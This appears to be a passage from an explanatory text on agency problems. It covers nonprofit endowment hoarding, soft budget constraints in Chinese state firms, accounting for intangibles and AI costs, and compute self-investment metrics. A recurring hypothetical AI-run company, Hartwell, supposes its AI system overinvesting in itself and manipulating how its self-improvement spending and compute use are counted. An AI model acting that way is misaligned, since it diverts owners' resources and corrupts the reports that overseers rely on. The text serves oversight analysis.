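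Core and his colleagues looked for self-serving managers in a much wider group, using the tax filings of 8,727 American nonprofits, mostly hospitals, schools and universities, from 1992 to 2001. They adapted the method that other researchers had used for excess cash in companies:

Excess endowment = (cash + savings + securities) ÷ annual expenses − predicted ratio

The prediction accounts for an organization's revenue fluctuations, size, ability to borrow, industry and state. A charity that spends $20 million a year and holds $50 million could operate for 2.5 years with no income. If similar charities hold enough for one year, its excess endowment is 1.5 years of expenses, or $30 million.

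An unusually large endowment could mean that the organization is saving for a big project, that donors trust it because they watch it closely, or that its managers are hoarding. Core and colleagues tested each explanation. Of the organizations that entered the top quarter for excess endowment, 62 percent were still there five years later, compared with 39 percent of companies in the equivalent study of cash holdings. Organizations that soon left the top quarter had increased their investment and charitable spending, which fits the saving explanation, while those that stayed showed no such increases, at least over two years.

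The organizations in the top quarter also spent 1.77 percentage points less of their budgets on charitable work and paid their chief executives about 8 percent more, the opposite of what closer monitoring by donors should have produced. Pay for all officers and directors took up an extra 0.4 percent of expenses. For a charity that spends $20 million a year, that is about $354,000 less for its programs and $80,000 more for its leaders' pay.

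These sums are tiny next to a $30 million excess. If hoarding does serious harm, most of it comes from the charitable work left undone while the money goes unspent, which the study could not measure. The prediction also explains less than a quarter of the variation in endowments, so much of the apparent excess may have a good reason. A charity with large investments may need a higher-paid chief executive to manage them.

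Calabrese and Gupta (2019), in *A Replication of "Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms"*, confirmed that excess endowments were not linked to growth in program spending. But they found that organizations with lasting excess endowments added more buildings and equipment. Those buildings could house useful programs or boost the prestige of the organizations' managers, and the accounts would look the same in both cases.

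### Who watches a charity?

A soup kitchen with no reserve must cut meals in a recession, just when more people are hungry, but a reserve gives managers money they could misuse. *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* (Fisman and Hubbard, 2003) compares the dilemma this creates for donors to the one Jensen described. The five trustees of Hawaii's Bishop Estate, a charitable trust with an endowment worth $10 billion in 1997, diverted money to political donations and to companies they owned, and a journalist exposed them.

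In the United States, state governments do most of the supervising of charities, and their powers vary widely. *Precautionary savings and the governance of nonprofit organizations* found that in states with weak oversight, managers' pay followed donations more closely and organizations saved a smaller share of each donation. A small reserve can therefore be a bad sign in a charity, just as it can in a badly governed company. *Constraining Managers without Owners* (Desai and Yetman, 2015) found that where rules for detecting and punishing misconduct were stronger, charitable spending was higher and managers' pay was lower.

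States with strict laws may also differ in other ways, such as having wealthier or more demanding donors, so a change in the law gives better evidence. New York changed its law to reduce chief executives' influence over their own pay. Babenko (2021), in *Regulating CEO Pay*, studied 14,765 nonprofits between 2009 and 2017 and found that chief executives' pay then fell by 2 to 3 percent. Donations, volunteer numbers and revenue rose, so the executives had apparently been paid more than was needed to keep them working hard.

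### Protecting the fund after losses

The most direct evidence of hoarding is what universities do when markets fall. Many pay out about 5 percent of the endowment's average value over the previous three years. Under that rule, a university whose endowment has been worth $1 billion throughout should pay out $50 million this year, even if the market crashes in the meantime. A university using its fund as insurance might pay out more.

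In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014) found that universities followed their own payout rules after gains, but many cut payouts below what those rules implied after losses. This pattern came from universities whose endowment was within 10 percent of its value when the current president took office. In the working-paper version, they estimated that a loss equal to 10 percent of the annual budget reduced the payout rate at these universities by 0.46 percentage points. For a university with a $1 billion endowment and a $1 billion budget, a $100 million loss would reduce the expected payout by $4.6 million. Losses had no significant effect at other universities.

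The researchers compared universities of the same type in the same state and year, which removes the effect of a local recession. The result barely changed when they accounted for laws that, at the time, stopped universities from spending a gift once it had fallen below its original value. The pattern fits well with a president wanting to leave a larger fund than he inherited. Neither insurance nor fairness between generations gives him a reason to care what the fund was worth when he arrived.

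The cuts reduced the number of faculty but not the number of administrators. Universities with a loss equal to 10 percent of their budget had 2.9 percent fewer tenured and tenure-track faculty that year than otherwise similar universities, and they lost a further 6.1 percent the next year. A $4.6 million shortfall in a $1 billion budget would not require faculty cuts this deep, so universities were probably also preparing for lower payouts in later years.

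### Two limits that the US government imposes

American private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company and make grants to others, must distribute about 5 percent of the value of their investments each year or pay a penalty tax. Reasonable administrative costs count toward the 5 percent. A foundation with $1 billion that earns 8 percent a year must distribute $50 million and can still grow by $30 million, so the rule slows accumulation without ending it. Hansmann noted that few large foundations had received their money on condition that they preserve it, yet most behaved as if they had.

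The rule also applies only to investments, so it constrains managers who hoard cash but not those who spend it on expansion. If Hartwell were a private foundation, it would have to pay out 5 percent of its $25 million in cash, or $1.25 million. Its servers would not count if it used them for its charitable work, so spending cash on more of them would reduce the required payout.

Universities have no minimum payout, but since 2017 the richest private ones have paid a tax on their investment income. The rate was 1.4 percent, and Tait (2025), in *Revisiting Henry Hansmann*, wrote while politicians were proposing to raise it to as much as 21 percent. The law that Congress passed in July 2025 settled on less, for tax years that begin after 2025:

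| Endowment per student | Tax on investment income |
|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
| $750,000 to $2 million | 4% |
| More than $2 million | 8% |

Colleges with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students are exempt from the tax on endowment income, however rich they are. A university with 5,000 students and a $9 billion endowment has $1.8 million per student. If its endowment earns $500 million, it owes $20 million, up from $7 million under the old rules. Once the endowment passes $10 billion, the rate doubles on all of the income, which gives the university a reason to admit more students or spend more. Apart from that threshold, a university owes the same amount whether it spends generously or hoards. Presidents who dislike seeing the fund shrink may respond to the tax by cutting payouts.

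Hansmann warned that limits on saving could push universities toward useless buildings or unproductive spending. These limits don't depend on whether the money does any good once it leaves the fund.

### The soft budget constraint

A state-owned company has an owner who can claim its profit, but its managers often have no reason to fear losses. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist who studied socialist factories, called this the soft budget constraint. A firm's budget constraint is hard if it must cover its spending from its income and from loans it can repay, and soft if the state regularly covers the shortfall. The Hungarian state could help with a subsidy, a tax concession, a loan that nobody expected the firm to repay, or permission to raise prices. A single unexpected rescue does not soften the constraint, because managers change their plans only if they expect help when they decide what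 to spend.

Kornai thought that managers everywhere want their organizations to grow. Under capitalism the fear of failure holds them back, but in the socialist economies he studied, firms' demand for investment money had almost no limit. The motive is much the same as in Jensen's theory, but Jensen's managers waste a surplus that their firm has earned, while a firm with a soft budget constraint can waste money it has not earned.

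Suppose a government owned Hartwell, and the AI system could spend $50 million on a warehouse network that was equally likely to bring in $90 million or nothing after a year. The average return is $45 million, worth $40.9 million today at a 10 percent cost of capital, so the net present value is −$9.1 million and Hartwell should refuse. Now suppose the government always replaces the $50 million if a project fails. Hartwell's average return rises to $70 million, worth $63.6 million today, and the project's net present value to Hartwell becomes $13.6 million. The network is as wasteful as before, but Hartwell's calculation leaves out the government's expected cost of $22.7 million.

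### Why a funder cannot commit to refuse

A government's promise never to rescue anyone would prevent all this only if managers believed it, and a model that Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin published in 1995 explains why they would not. In the model, some projects finish on time and others turn out to need more money halfway through. The managers know which kind they have, but the funder does not.

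Suppose a ministry gives Hartwell $50 million for a new planning center. A year later, Hartwell reports that it needs another $50 million. The finished center will be worth $70 million, and an unfinished one is worth nothing. Ignoring interest, the ministry would never have agreed at the start to spend $100 million on a center worth $70 million. But the first $50 million is already spent, and another $50 million will now buy a center worth $70 million, so the ministry pays. Hartwell's AI system could foresee this and propose the center anyway, even if it would never have proposed a center it expected the ministry to leave unfinished.

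Dewatripont and Maskin showed that smaller lenders can solve the problem because they have too little money to make a second loan. Suppose a small bank makes the first loan and must find another lender for the second. The center is worth $70 million only if the first bank supervises it closely, which is costly. The second lender will want at least $50 million of that, leaving the first bank with $20 million at most. Since most of the benefit would go to the other lender, the first bank supervises less, and the center ends up worth perhaps $45 million. No second lender will put in $50 million for that, so the project ends. Managers who expect this do not propose the project.

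The same mechanism also stops some good projects. If the finished center would be worth $120 million, the $100 million is well spent, but a group of small lenders may still fail to agree on the second payment. In the model, many small lenders favor quick projects over slow ones that are worth more. Relying on them therefore means losing some good projects to avoid having a funder who can't stop bad ones.

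The argument applies to any funder with ample money, whether or not it is a state. Within Hartwell, the AI system is in the ministry's position because it funds several subsidiaries from profits that no outside lender examines. Each time a subsidiary's project runs over budget, finishing it may be the right decision, even though the payments as a whole lose money. An owner who reviewed only the latest request would approve every one. Shareholders should therefore compare the total cost of a finished project with the system's forecast from before the first payment.

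### Overinvestment in Chinese state firms

Most of the recent evidence comes from China, where state-owned and private companies operate side by side in the same industries. David Dollar and Shang-Jin Wei surveyed 12,400 firms in 120 Chinese cities for the years 2002 to 2004. State-owned firms earned significantly lower returns on capital than private or foreign firms, even after adjustment for industry, location and size. Dollar and Wei estimated that if China had allocated capital better, it could have used 8 percent less without slowing its growth.

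Low returns could come from managing good factories poorly as well as from building too many. In 2011, Shimin Chen, Zheng Sun, Song Tang and Donghui Wu studied investment directly and found that, among listed Chinese companies, spending by state-controlled firms responded much less to Tobin's q than spending by private ones. Political connections weakened the response further in state firms but not in private firms, which suggests that officials were influencing the decisions. However, Tobin's q, already a poor measure of investment opportunities in China, may have been worse for state firms, because for years most state-held shares could not be traded.

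After the 2008 financial crisis, Chinese banks greatly increased lending in 2009 and 2010 as part of the government's stimulus. Lin William Cong, Haoyu Gao, Jacopo Ponticelli and Xiaoguang Yang matched loans from the 19 largest banks with the accounts of manufacturing firms. They found that the extra credit went disproportionately to state-owned firms and to firms that produced less with each unit of capital. Before 2008, capital had been moving toward private firms. The researchers attributed the reversal to the government's implicit guarantee of state-owned firms, which matters most to lenders in a recession.

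If expected rescues cause overinvestment, state firms should invest less once a rescue becomes doubtful. In April 2015 Baoding Tianwei, a maker of electrical equipment, became the first state-owned company to default on a bond in China's domestic market. Shuang Jin, Wei Wang and Zilong Zhang found that lenders then charged other state firms more, and that those firms borrowed and invested less. This is a more direct test of Kornai's argument than a comparison of average returns, because the default changed what managers and lenders could expect without changing the firms' factories. The firms may also have cut some good projects, since more expensive loans discourage good and bad investments alike.

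Private firms can have soft budgets too. In July 2025 China's leaders began a campaign against what they call involution, competition in which companies keep adding capacity and cutting prices until hardly anyone makes money. Solar panel and electric car makers were among the main targets. Many are private, but local governments had supported them with cheap land, loans and subsidies, and had good reason to keep local employers open.

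### Who receives the dividends?

From 1994 to 2007 China's central state-owned groups paid the government taxes but no dividends. In 2007 the government began collecting a share of profits, at 10 percent for industries such as oil, power and tobacco, and 5 percent for most others. In 2013 the Communist Party promised to raise the share to 30 percent by 2020. The 2014 rates were 25 percent for tobacco, 20 percent for oil, power, telecommunications and coal, and 10 or 15 percent for most of the rest. In January 2024 the government told officials to extend the system to more state firms.

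At the 20 percent rate, Hartwell would pay the government $20 million of its $100 million profit and keep $80 million, twice what its good projects need. A single rate for an industry leaves too much money with firms that have run out of good projects and may leave too little with firms that have many. Wei Minghai and Liu Jianhua reported in 2007 that listed state firms that paid low cash dividends overinvested more. The result fits Jensen's theory, although firms that want to expand also have a reason to pay low dividends.

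Published figures can also overstate payouts. Many large Chinese state companies are listed subsidiaries of unlisted state groups. PetroChina, the country's largest oil producer, pays out about half of its profit, but most of the money goes to its parent, China National Petroleum Corporation, which the government allows to keep the larger part of its own profit. A dividend paid from one level of a state group to the next stays under the control of the group's managers. For the same reason, Hartwell's shareholders should ignore any dividend that a subsidiary pays to Hartwell.

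Even the money that reaches the government may go back to state firms. In the early years, most of the dividends returned to them as new capital and help with restructuring. In 2025 the finance ministry put 500 billion yuan, about $69 billion, into four of the largest state banks, more than the central government usually collects in a year from its nonfinancial firms. The banks were not failing, but falling interest rates had squeezed their profits, and the government wanted them to keep lending.

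### Public aims that profit does not capture

Governments often own companies because they want something other than profit, so low returns do not prove that state managers waste money. Chong-En Bai, David Li, Zhigang Tao and Yijiang Wang argued in 2000 that Chinese state firms were also keeping people employed while the country lacked proper unemployment insurance. In their view, pushing managers hard toward profit would have caused unrest whose harm outweighed the savings.

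For example, in 2019 the World Bank estimated that China's high-speed rail network, as it stood in 2015, produced an economic return of 8 percent a year. The estimate counts benefits such as travelers' saved time, much of whose value never reaches the railway's accounts. Those lines joined some of the country's largest cities, so later lines through less populated regions probably return less. Still, an analyst who looked only at the railway's profits would have called some worthwhile lines overinvestment.

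The same reply could excuse Hartwell. If a city owned the company and the extra servers were also used to plan faster ambulance routes, the $55 million purchase would be justified if those routes were worth at least $3 million to residents. Faster ambulances have no market price, so the claim would be hard to disprove, and the AI system that wanted the servers might also estimate the benefit.

Justin Yifu Lin, Fang Cai and Zhou Li explained in 1998 why such claims are dangerous. A government that gives a firm public duties has to cover the resulting losses. But it can't tell which losses come from the duties and which from bad management, so it ends up covering both, and managers can blame every failure on their public role. Public aims can therefore justify some low returns, but they also cause soft budgets. The usual remedy is to pay the firm a price set in advance for each duty. The ministry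 could pay Hartwell $3 million for the ambulance routes and expect the rest of the company to earn its cost of capital.

### A missing claimant and a missing threat

No one is entitled to a charity's surplus, but a charity without an endowment may close when its donors leave. Many charities therefore have a hard budget constraint until they have saved enough to soften it themselves. A protected state firm doesn't face the threat of failure. The government has a claim on its surplus, but it also employs the managers, is held responsible for the jobs and often returns the dividends to the firm.

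Surplus tends to go to different places in nonprofits and state firms. American nonprofits with large reserves mostly kept them, and any harm showed up as slightly higher pay and slightly less charity. Chinese state firms built more capacity than their returns justified. A donor can therefore learn something from the size of a charity's reserve and how long the charity has held it. A state firm's cash balance would tell a taxpayer little. The taxpayer needs to know what the firm's new factories earn, including any public benefit the government agreed to pay for.

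When an organization has no owner to claim its surplus, the government sometimes takes it. Hansmann notes that China's Tang dynasty confiscated the wealth of Buddhist monasteries in 845, and that the English crown took the monasteries' property in the sixteenth century, partly because people thought the monasteries had too much wealth for the services they provided. Such seizures are rare and crude, and they hurt useful institutions along with wasteful ones.

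Hartwell still has shareholders who can claim its profit, and it could in principle fail. If the shareholders transferred their shares to an entity with no owners, no private owner would have a claim to that profit. Hartwell could also stop facing the risk of failure, without any legal change, if so many retailers came to depend on its routes that a government would not let it close. A company in both positions could keep all its profit and expect help with its losses.

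## Which self-investment do financial statements fail to show?

Owners have a claim on profit only after a company has deducted its costs, which can include much of what it spends on its own growth. Hartwell's servers appear in its accounts as assets, but if its AI agents spend a month improving the software that sets its prices and plans its budget, the accounts will probably treat that work as a running cost, like electricity. Most measures of overinvestment start from reported profit, assets or investment, so they miss this spending.

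### The 1974 rule

Accountants either expense a cost, deducting all of it from the year's profit, or capitalize it, recording an asset and deducting the cost gradually over the asset's life. Suppose Hartwell spends $10 million on servers that last five years, and another $10 million on agent time for improvements that will also last five years. The servers reduce this year's profit by $2 million and leave an $8 million asset on the balance sheet, while the agents' work reduces profit by $10 million and adds no asset.

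In October 1974 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting rules, told companies to expense nearly all research and development immediately and to publish the yearly total. According to Sinning, who studied how much the rule helps investors, the Board thought the link between research spending and later benefits was too uncertain for a recorded asset to be useful. The main exception is equipment that a company could also use for something else. Hartwell would therefore record a server it buys for research as an asset, but expense computing time it rents for the same research.

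Researchers can add a company's published research spending back to its investment, as in Richardson's formula and marginal q. But the American accounting definition of research excludes software that a company develops for its own selling or administrative work. Hartwell could record improvements to its pricing and budgeting systems as ordinary operating costs, and outsiders would have no separate figure to add back.

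### Buying an asset or building it

The treatment also depends on how a company got the asset. If Hartwell buys a startup, it must record the startup's software, customer relationships and even unfinished research as assets. If it buys only the unfinished research, it usually has to expense the price, and if its own agents do the research, it expenses the cost of their work. FASB's *Accounting for and Disclosure of Intangibles* (2025) reports some support for treating purchased research the same way in every kind of deal, but minimal support for recording intangible assets that companies develop themselves. An AI system that expands by buying companies will therefore seem to grow faster than one that builds the same things internally.

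Under the older American rule, a company that builds software for its own use expenses the planning stage, capitalizes most of the cost of writing and testing the software, and then expenses training and maintenance. For software that it will sell, it expenses the work until it has shown that the product is technically feasible. Kruger (2026), in *Accounting for AI Development Costs Under US GAAP*, notes that the United States has no accounting rules specific to AI, so companies generally apply the software rules by analogy.

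EisnerAmper (2026), an accounting firm, explains that a company can capitalize training data it buys while developing a model for its own use, but must always expense data it generates. Hartwell's own delivery records would therefore never appear as an asset, though similar records bought from a rival could. Crowe's *How to Account for AI Spend Under US GAAP* says that companies usually have to expense subscription fees for AI models. For AI tools and agents that write software, Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* says that whether a company can capitalize the cost depends partly on whether it can tie the cost directly to a qualifying project. Hartwell often could not do this for an agent that improves its systems between customer jobs.

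### Hartwell's accounts with the spending added back

Suppose that in the years when Hartwell was smaller, it spent $10 million a year on computing and agent time to improve its own systems and recorded all of it as operating cost. Counting that money as investment changes the earlier results:

| | As reported | With the $10 million a year added back |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $30 million | $40 million |
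| Maintenance | $8 million | $8 million |
| New investment | $18 million | $28 million |
| Expected new investment | $10 million | $10 million |
| Free cash flow | $12 million | $22 million |
| Overinvestment | $8 million | $18 million |
| Money kept over five years | $100 million | $150 million |
| Rise in market value over five years | $70 million | $70 million |
| Value created per retained dollar | 70 cents | 47 cents |

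The AI system now appears to have overinvested 82 percent of free cash flow instead of 67 percent. The value created per retained dollar falls because shareholders gave up $150 million rather than $100 million for the same rise in market value.

The adjusted figures assume that comparable firms have no such spending, so that the regression still predicts $10 million. If they do, the prediction should rise by the same amount:

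Adjusted overinvestment = $18 million − comparable firms' unreported spending

If similar firms each spend $6 million a year on improving themselves, Hartwell's overinvestment is $12 million. If they each spend $10 million, it is $8 million, the same as the original estimate, and if they spend more than that, the original estimate was too high. Hartwell's shareholders can't easily find out how much these rivals spend, because the rivals' accounts omit the same information.

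The figures are also correct only if the whole $10 million built something new. If $4 million of it only kept existing systems working, that part counts as maintenance. Free cash flow is then 40 − 12 − 10 = $18 million, and overinvestment is 24 − 10 = $14 million.

The 47 cents may be too low. Hartwell deducted the $10 million from its taxable income, so at the American federal rate of 21 percent it could have paid out only $7.9 million of it. That raises the figure to about 50 cents. If the improvements were worth the $50 million they cost but the share price included none of that, the true gain was $120 million, or 80 cents for each dollar kept. That is more than the reported 70 cents but still less than a dollar.

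### How researchers estimate the missing assets

To estimate a company's intangible assets, researchers add up its past spending and subtract a fixed fraction each year for the value that the assets lose:

Stock at year end = (1 − δ) × stock at the start of the year + the year's investment

δ is the depreciation rate. Peters and Taylor apply this formula to two kinds of spending. All research spending builds what they call knowledge capital. For most industries with an official estimate they take δ from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, whose rates run from 10 to 40 percent, and they use 15 percent elsewhere. They also treat 30 percent of selling, general and administrative expenses, which include advertising, training and managers' pay, as investment in organization capital, which loses 20 percent of its value a year. Both stocks go into the denominator of q alongside physical assets and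 purchased intangibles.

Hartwell's q falls when researchers count its improvements. After the five years its market value was $270 million and its book value $200 million. If it has no debt and its book value is a fair estimate of what its recorded assets would cost to replace, its q is 1.35. The table shows the effect of adding five years of spending at $10 million a year, starting from nothing:

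| Depreciation rate | Value of the improvements | Hartwell's q |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | $0 | 1.35 |
| 40% | $23.1 million | 1.21 |
| 15% | $37.1 million | 1.14 |

Leaving out intangible assets makes Hartwell's investment look smaller and its opportunities look better than they are. Both errors make the AI system look more restrained than it is, unless comparable firms' figures are wrong by as much.

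Counting intangible assets also changes the evidence on why companies invest. In the published version of their paper, Peters and Taylor found that Tobin's q explained intangible investment about as well as physical investment. In firms and years with more intangible capital, investment followed q more closely and cash flow less closely. This is some evidence against a simple reading of Jensen's theory, in which managers with spare cash could waste it especially easily on expensed projects. Intangible capital also adjusted more slowly when opportunities changed, so a company that keeps funding research after its prospects worsen may only be slow to adjust.

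Ewens, Peters and Wang (2019), in *Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices*, replaced the assumed rates with estimates based on the prices companies fetched when they were sold or failed. A buyer must divide the purchase price among the target's assets, which puts a value on intangibles that the target never recorded. The researchers compared these values with the targets' past spending to estimate how much of that spending's value remained. In an early draft, which used more than 1,500 acquisitions, they estimated that research depreciated by an average of 24 percent a year. Intangible stocks calculated from the 2019 estimates were 15 percent smaller on average than those calculated from the usual rates, varied more between industries, and explained companies' market values better.

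Their method has a weakness, since a purchase price includes any overpayment, and the evidence on acquisitions suggests that some buyers overpay a lot. Still, market prices are a better basis than a rate chosen by convention.

Neither method would detect an AI system shifting money toward itself. Suppose Hartwell has $40 million in administrative expenses, including $10 million for improving its own systems. Under the 30 percent rule, $12 million of the total counts as investment. If the AI system moved another $10 million from customer service to its own improvement, neither the $40 million total nor the $12 million estimate would change.

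### Should companies record these assets?

The argument for capitalizing is that investors need the information. Companies increasingly depend on assets that never reach their balance sheets. The stocks of intangible capital that Ewens and colleagues estimated explain market values well, which is evidence that the past spending created lasting assets. Expensing also makes a young company look like it is losing money while it builds valuable software.

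The argument against recording research and development spending as an asset is that managers would have to judge their own projects' chances of success. The textbook chapter *Accounting for Research and Development* points out that these chances can be hard to determine for years, and that managers could manipulate the estimates for most of that time. Often only the amount spent is certain.

Hartwell's accounts would be easy to manipulate. If it capitalized the $10 million it spends each year and wrote off each year's spending over five years, its profit would be $8 million higher in the first year, $6 million higher in the second, and no higher from the fifth year on. By then it would have a $20 million asset on its balance sheet. The AI system could prolong the gain by raising its spending every year, assuming a ten-year life, or keeping failed projects on the balance sheet. The system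 would be estimating the value of improvements to itself, and few members of a board that meets four times a year could contradict it.

Investors have mostly asked for a simpler change, more detailed disclosure. In December 2024, FASB's staff asked the public in *Recognition of Intangibles* whether to change the rules, and received 43 letters. According to FASB's summary, investors wanted to keep the present rules for recording research and internally developed intangibles but to see the spending in more detail. The CFA Institute, a professional association of investment analysts, wants companies to disclose the types, costs and internal measures of their intangibles before anyone decides which should be recorded as assets. Chen, Davenport and colleagues (2026), in *The FASB Is Evaluating Ways to Improve Accounting for Intangibles*, also favor more disclosure over new rules on capitalizing.

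Disclosure is better for an owner worried about self-serving managers. Shareholders who know that Hartwell spent $10 million on its own systems can apply their own depreciation rate. If they see only a $20 million asset, they must trust the AI system's depreciation rate and its assessment of its own work.

### Rule changes from 2024 to 2026

In September 2025, FASB's *ASU 2025-06* (2025) changed the rule on software that companies develop for their own use. It drops the project stages, which had become outdated because many companies no longer develop software in a fixed sequence. A company now capitalizes its costs once managers have committed the money and will probably complete the software and use it as intended, provided there is no significant uncertainty about its development (RSM, 2025). Novel or unproven features create such uncertainty until coding and testing resolve it. The rule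 takes effect for financial years that begin after December 15, 2027, and FASB expects little change for most software.

Under this test, Hartwell would capitalize a routine upgrade to its billing program and expense an experiment in making its agents better planners. Such experiments are harder for outsiders to judge, and spending on them will remain mixed with other costs. Lugo (2025), in *FASB Unveils New Rules Streamlining Internal Software Accounting for Modern Development Methods*, cites an accountant who observed that companies do not record much of their work refining AI models as an asset.

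The Board has left the 1974 rule on research unchanged. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reports that on May 13 it voted against starting a project on research accounting, which would have covered the design and testing of AI tools. But Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026) reports that in the same discussion the Board advised its staff on further research and made no decisions.

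Companies in many other countries follow international standards, which require them to expense research but capitalize development once they can show, among other things, that the product is technically feasible and will probably bring in money. Part of Hartwell's $10 million could be an asset under international rules and a cost under American ones, which distorts comparisons between companies in different countries. On November 19, 2026, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the international rules, decided to review when companies should record intangible assets and to improve what they disclose about them. According to IASB's *Intangible Assets* (2026), 12 of its 13 members agreed.

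The American change that investors will notice soonest is a rule the FASB issued in November 2024, which requires listed companies to show how much of their main expense lines went to staff pay and benefits, inventory purchases, and depreciation and amortization. Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* (2026) explains that the rule adds notes to the accounts without changing what counts as an asset. Companies must publish the first breakdowns in their annual reports for 2027. Some asked for more time, but the FASB's chair, Richard Jones, said in June 2026 that the deadline stood, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accounting Leader Reiterates Corporate Expense Rules Deadline* (2026).

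Investors in an ordinary software company can use its pay figure to estimate roughly how much it spends on the people who build its products. That figure is much less useful for Hartwell, whose agents draw no salary. If Hartwell owns the servers they run on, part of the agents' cost will appear as depreciation, together with the cost of planning customers' routes. If it rents the computing time, the cost will fall into the remaining expenses, which companies only have to describe in words. Either way, shareholders would have to ask separately how much of the agents' time went to customers and how much to Hartwell itself.

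## How much compute and capital does an AI organization spend on its own systems?

The self-investment share is the fraction of an organization's resources that goes to enlarging or improving the organization itself. Owners can calculate it for money or for compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems:

Share of money = (new investment + running costs spent on improvement) ÷ (all running costs + new investment)

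Share of compute = computing time spent on improvement or expansion ÷ all computing time

Suppose that in the year Hartwell invested $95 million, it also paid $200 million in running costs, including $20 million for agents and computing that improved its own systems. The share of its money spent on self-expansion is (95 + 20) ÷ (200 + 95), or 39 percent. But $40 million of the investment went to projects that shareholders should want. If the AI system had paid out the other $55 million to shareholders, the share would have been 60 ÷ 240, or 25 percent. So the right share depends on how many good projects a company has.

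The money version counts a new server as growth on the day Hartwell buys it, but only the compute version shows whether Hartwell then uses the server for five years to plan customers' routes or to improve its own agents.

### Work that serves two purposes

Hartwell's computing records for the year might look like this:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Planning customers' routes | 25 |
| Billing, pricing and budgeting | 5 |
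| Improving Hartwell's own systems | 10 |
| Work that did both | 10 |

Some work is mixed. For example, an agent planning a retailer's routes might fix a flaw in the planning software, which helps that retailer today and Hartwell from then on. The self-investment share is 20 percent if none of the mixed work counts, 30 percent if half of it does, and 40 percent if all of it does. If the AI system chooses how to count mixed work, it can move the figure by up to 20 points without changing anything it does.

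Training causes a similar problem, because the same model can serve customers and the organization's own agents. Suppose $12 million of Hartwell's $20 million went into training a new planning model, and customers' routes later take up two thirds of the model's running time. Then only $4 million of the training cost is self-investment, and the share of money falls from 39 to 36 percent. But nobody knows those proportions during training, and they change if internal agents start using the model more.

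Large AI developers also share their machines with other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use their parent companies' chips, and that the line between their research and the parents' ordinary business is not clean. Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the computing used in these sales and records all the revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20 percent of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models and did not pay for the computing.

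If OpenAI used half of its own compute for research, and counting Microsoft's machines added 25 percent to the total (a high estimate), the research share would drop from 50 to 40 percent. Leaving those machines out is probably better for judging OpenAI's managers, who may not have been able to switch them to research.

### Two proposed metrics

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research. Two of them come close to the self-investment share. One is the distribution of compute across training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Inference means running a trained model, and internal inference means running it for the company's own work, such as research agents. The other metric is the capital share of research spending:

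Capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

If a company spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on pay and other research costs, the capital share of its research spending is 60 percent. If agents that cost $10 million then replace researchers who cost $20 million, the share rises to 78 percent (70 ÷ 90). But the share would also rise from 60 to 69 percent (90 ÷ 130) if the price of computing went up by half and nothing else changed.

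| | Distribution of compute | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sign of automation | More internal inference, especially relative to external use | A higher share |
| Feasibility | Moderate to high; sorting the uses is the main difficulty | High; companies already track the costs for budgets and tax |
| Other causes of a change | More efficient methods, market conditions, investors' demands | Larger training runs, computing prices, waste |
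| Commercial sensitivity | High | Moderate |

Chan and colleagues list waste among the other causes because they want to measure automation. An owner who suspects empire-building is looking for waste, so automation is the innocent explanation.

Hartwell's shareholders would learn very little from its capital share. Hartwell has almost no human researchers to replace, so that share is near 100 percent whether or not its AI system is loyal. The distribution of compute is still useful to them, because it separates the agents' work for customers from their work for the company.

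Chan and colleagues also mention a broader measure, the network-adjusted capital share, which the economist Phil Trammell proposed in 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* defines it as the part of each dollar spent on a good that ultimately pays for capital rather than labor, across the whole supply chain. Suppose 30 cents of each dollar Hartwell pays for a server goes to the maker's machines and owners, 20 cents goes to its workers, and 50 cents goes to a chip supplier that spends 40 percent of its income on labor. The network-adjusted share is then 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 60 percent.

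A reading of 100 percent would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without human work. In July 2026 the lab's reading for American electronics manufacturing was flat or falling slightly, and the highest reading for any industry was below its peak from earlier this century. The measure indicates how far an AI-run organization could expand before it needed human workers somewhere in its supply chain, but not whether a particular company serves its owners.

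### What AI developers spend

The share of OpenAI's compute used for research has fallen. In 2024, most of its compute went to experiments rather than to serving customers or to the final training runs that produce finished models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. In 2025, its compute was split about evenly between research and inference, Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

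OpenAI's research compute probably grew even as its share of the total fell, so an owner who watched only the share could have mistaken the change for restraint. Epoch measures capacity by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and estimates that OpenAI had about 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If the even split still held at the end of 2025, about 870,000 of those were used for research, more than twice OpenAI's entire fleet a year earlier.

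Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
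| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Research as a share of compute spending | 60% | 79% | 95% |

The Chinese figures come from the companies' share prospectuses. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year. The ranking mostly reflects how many customers each company had. Z.ai had little revenue and few customers to serve, as is normal for a young company, so it spent 95 percent of its compute budget on research.

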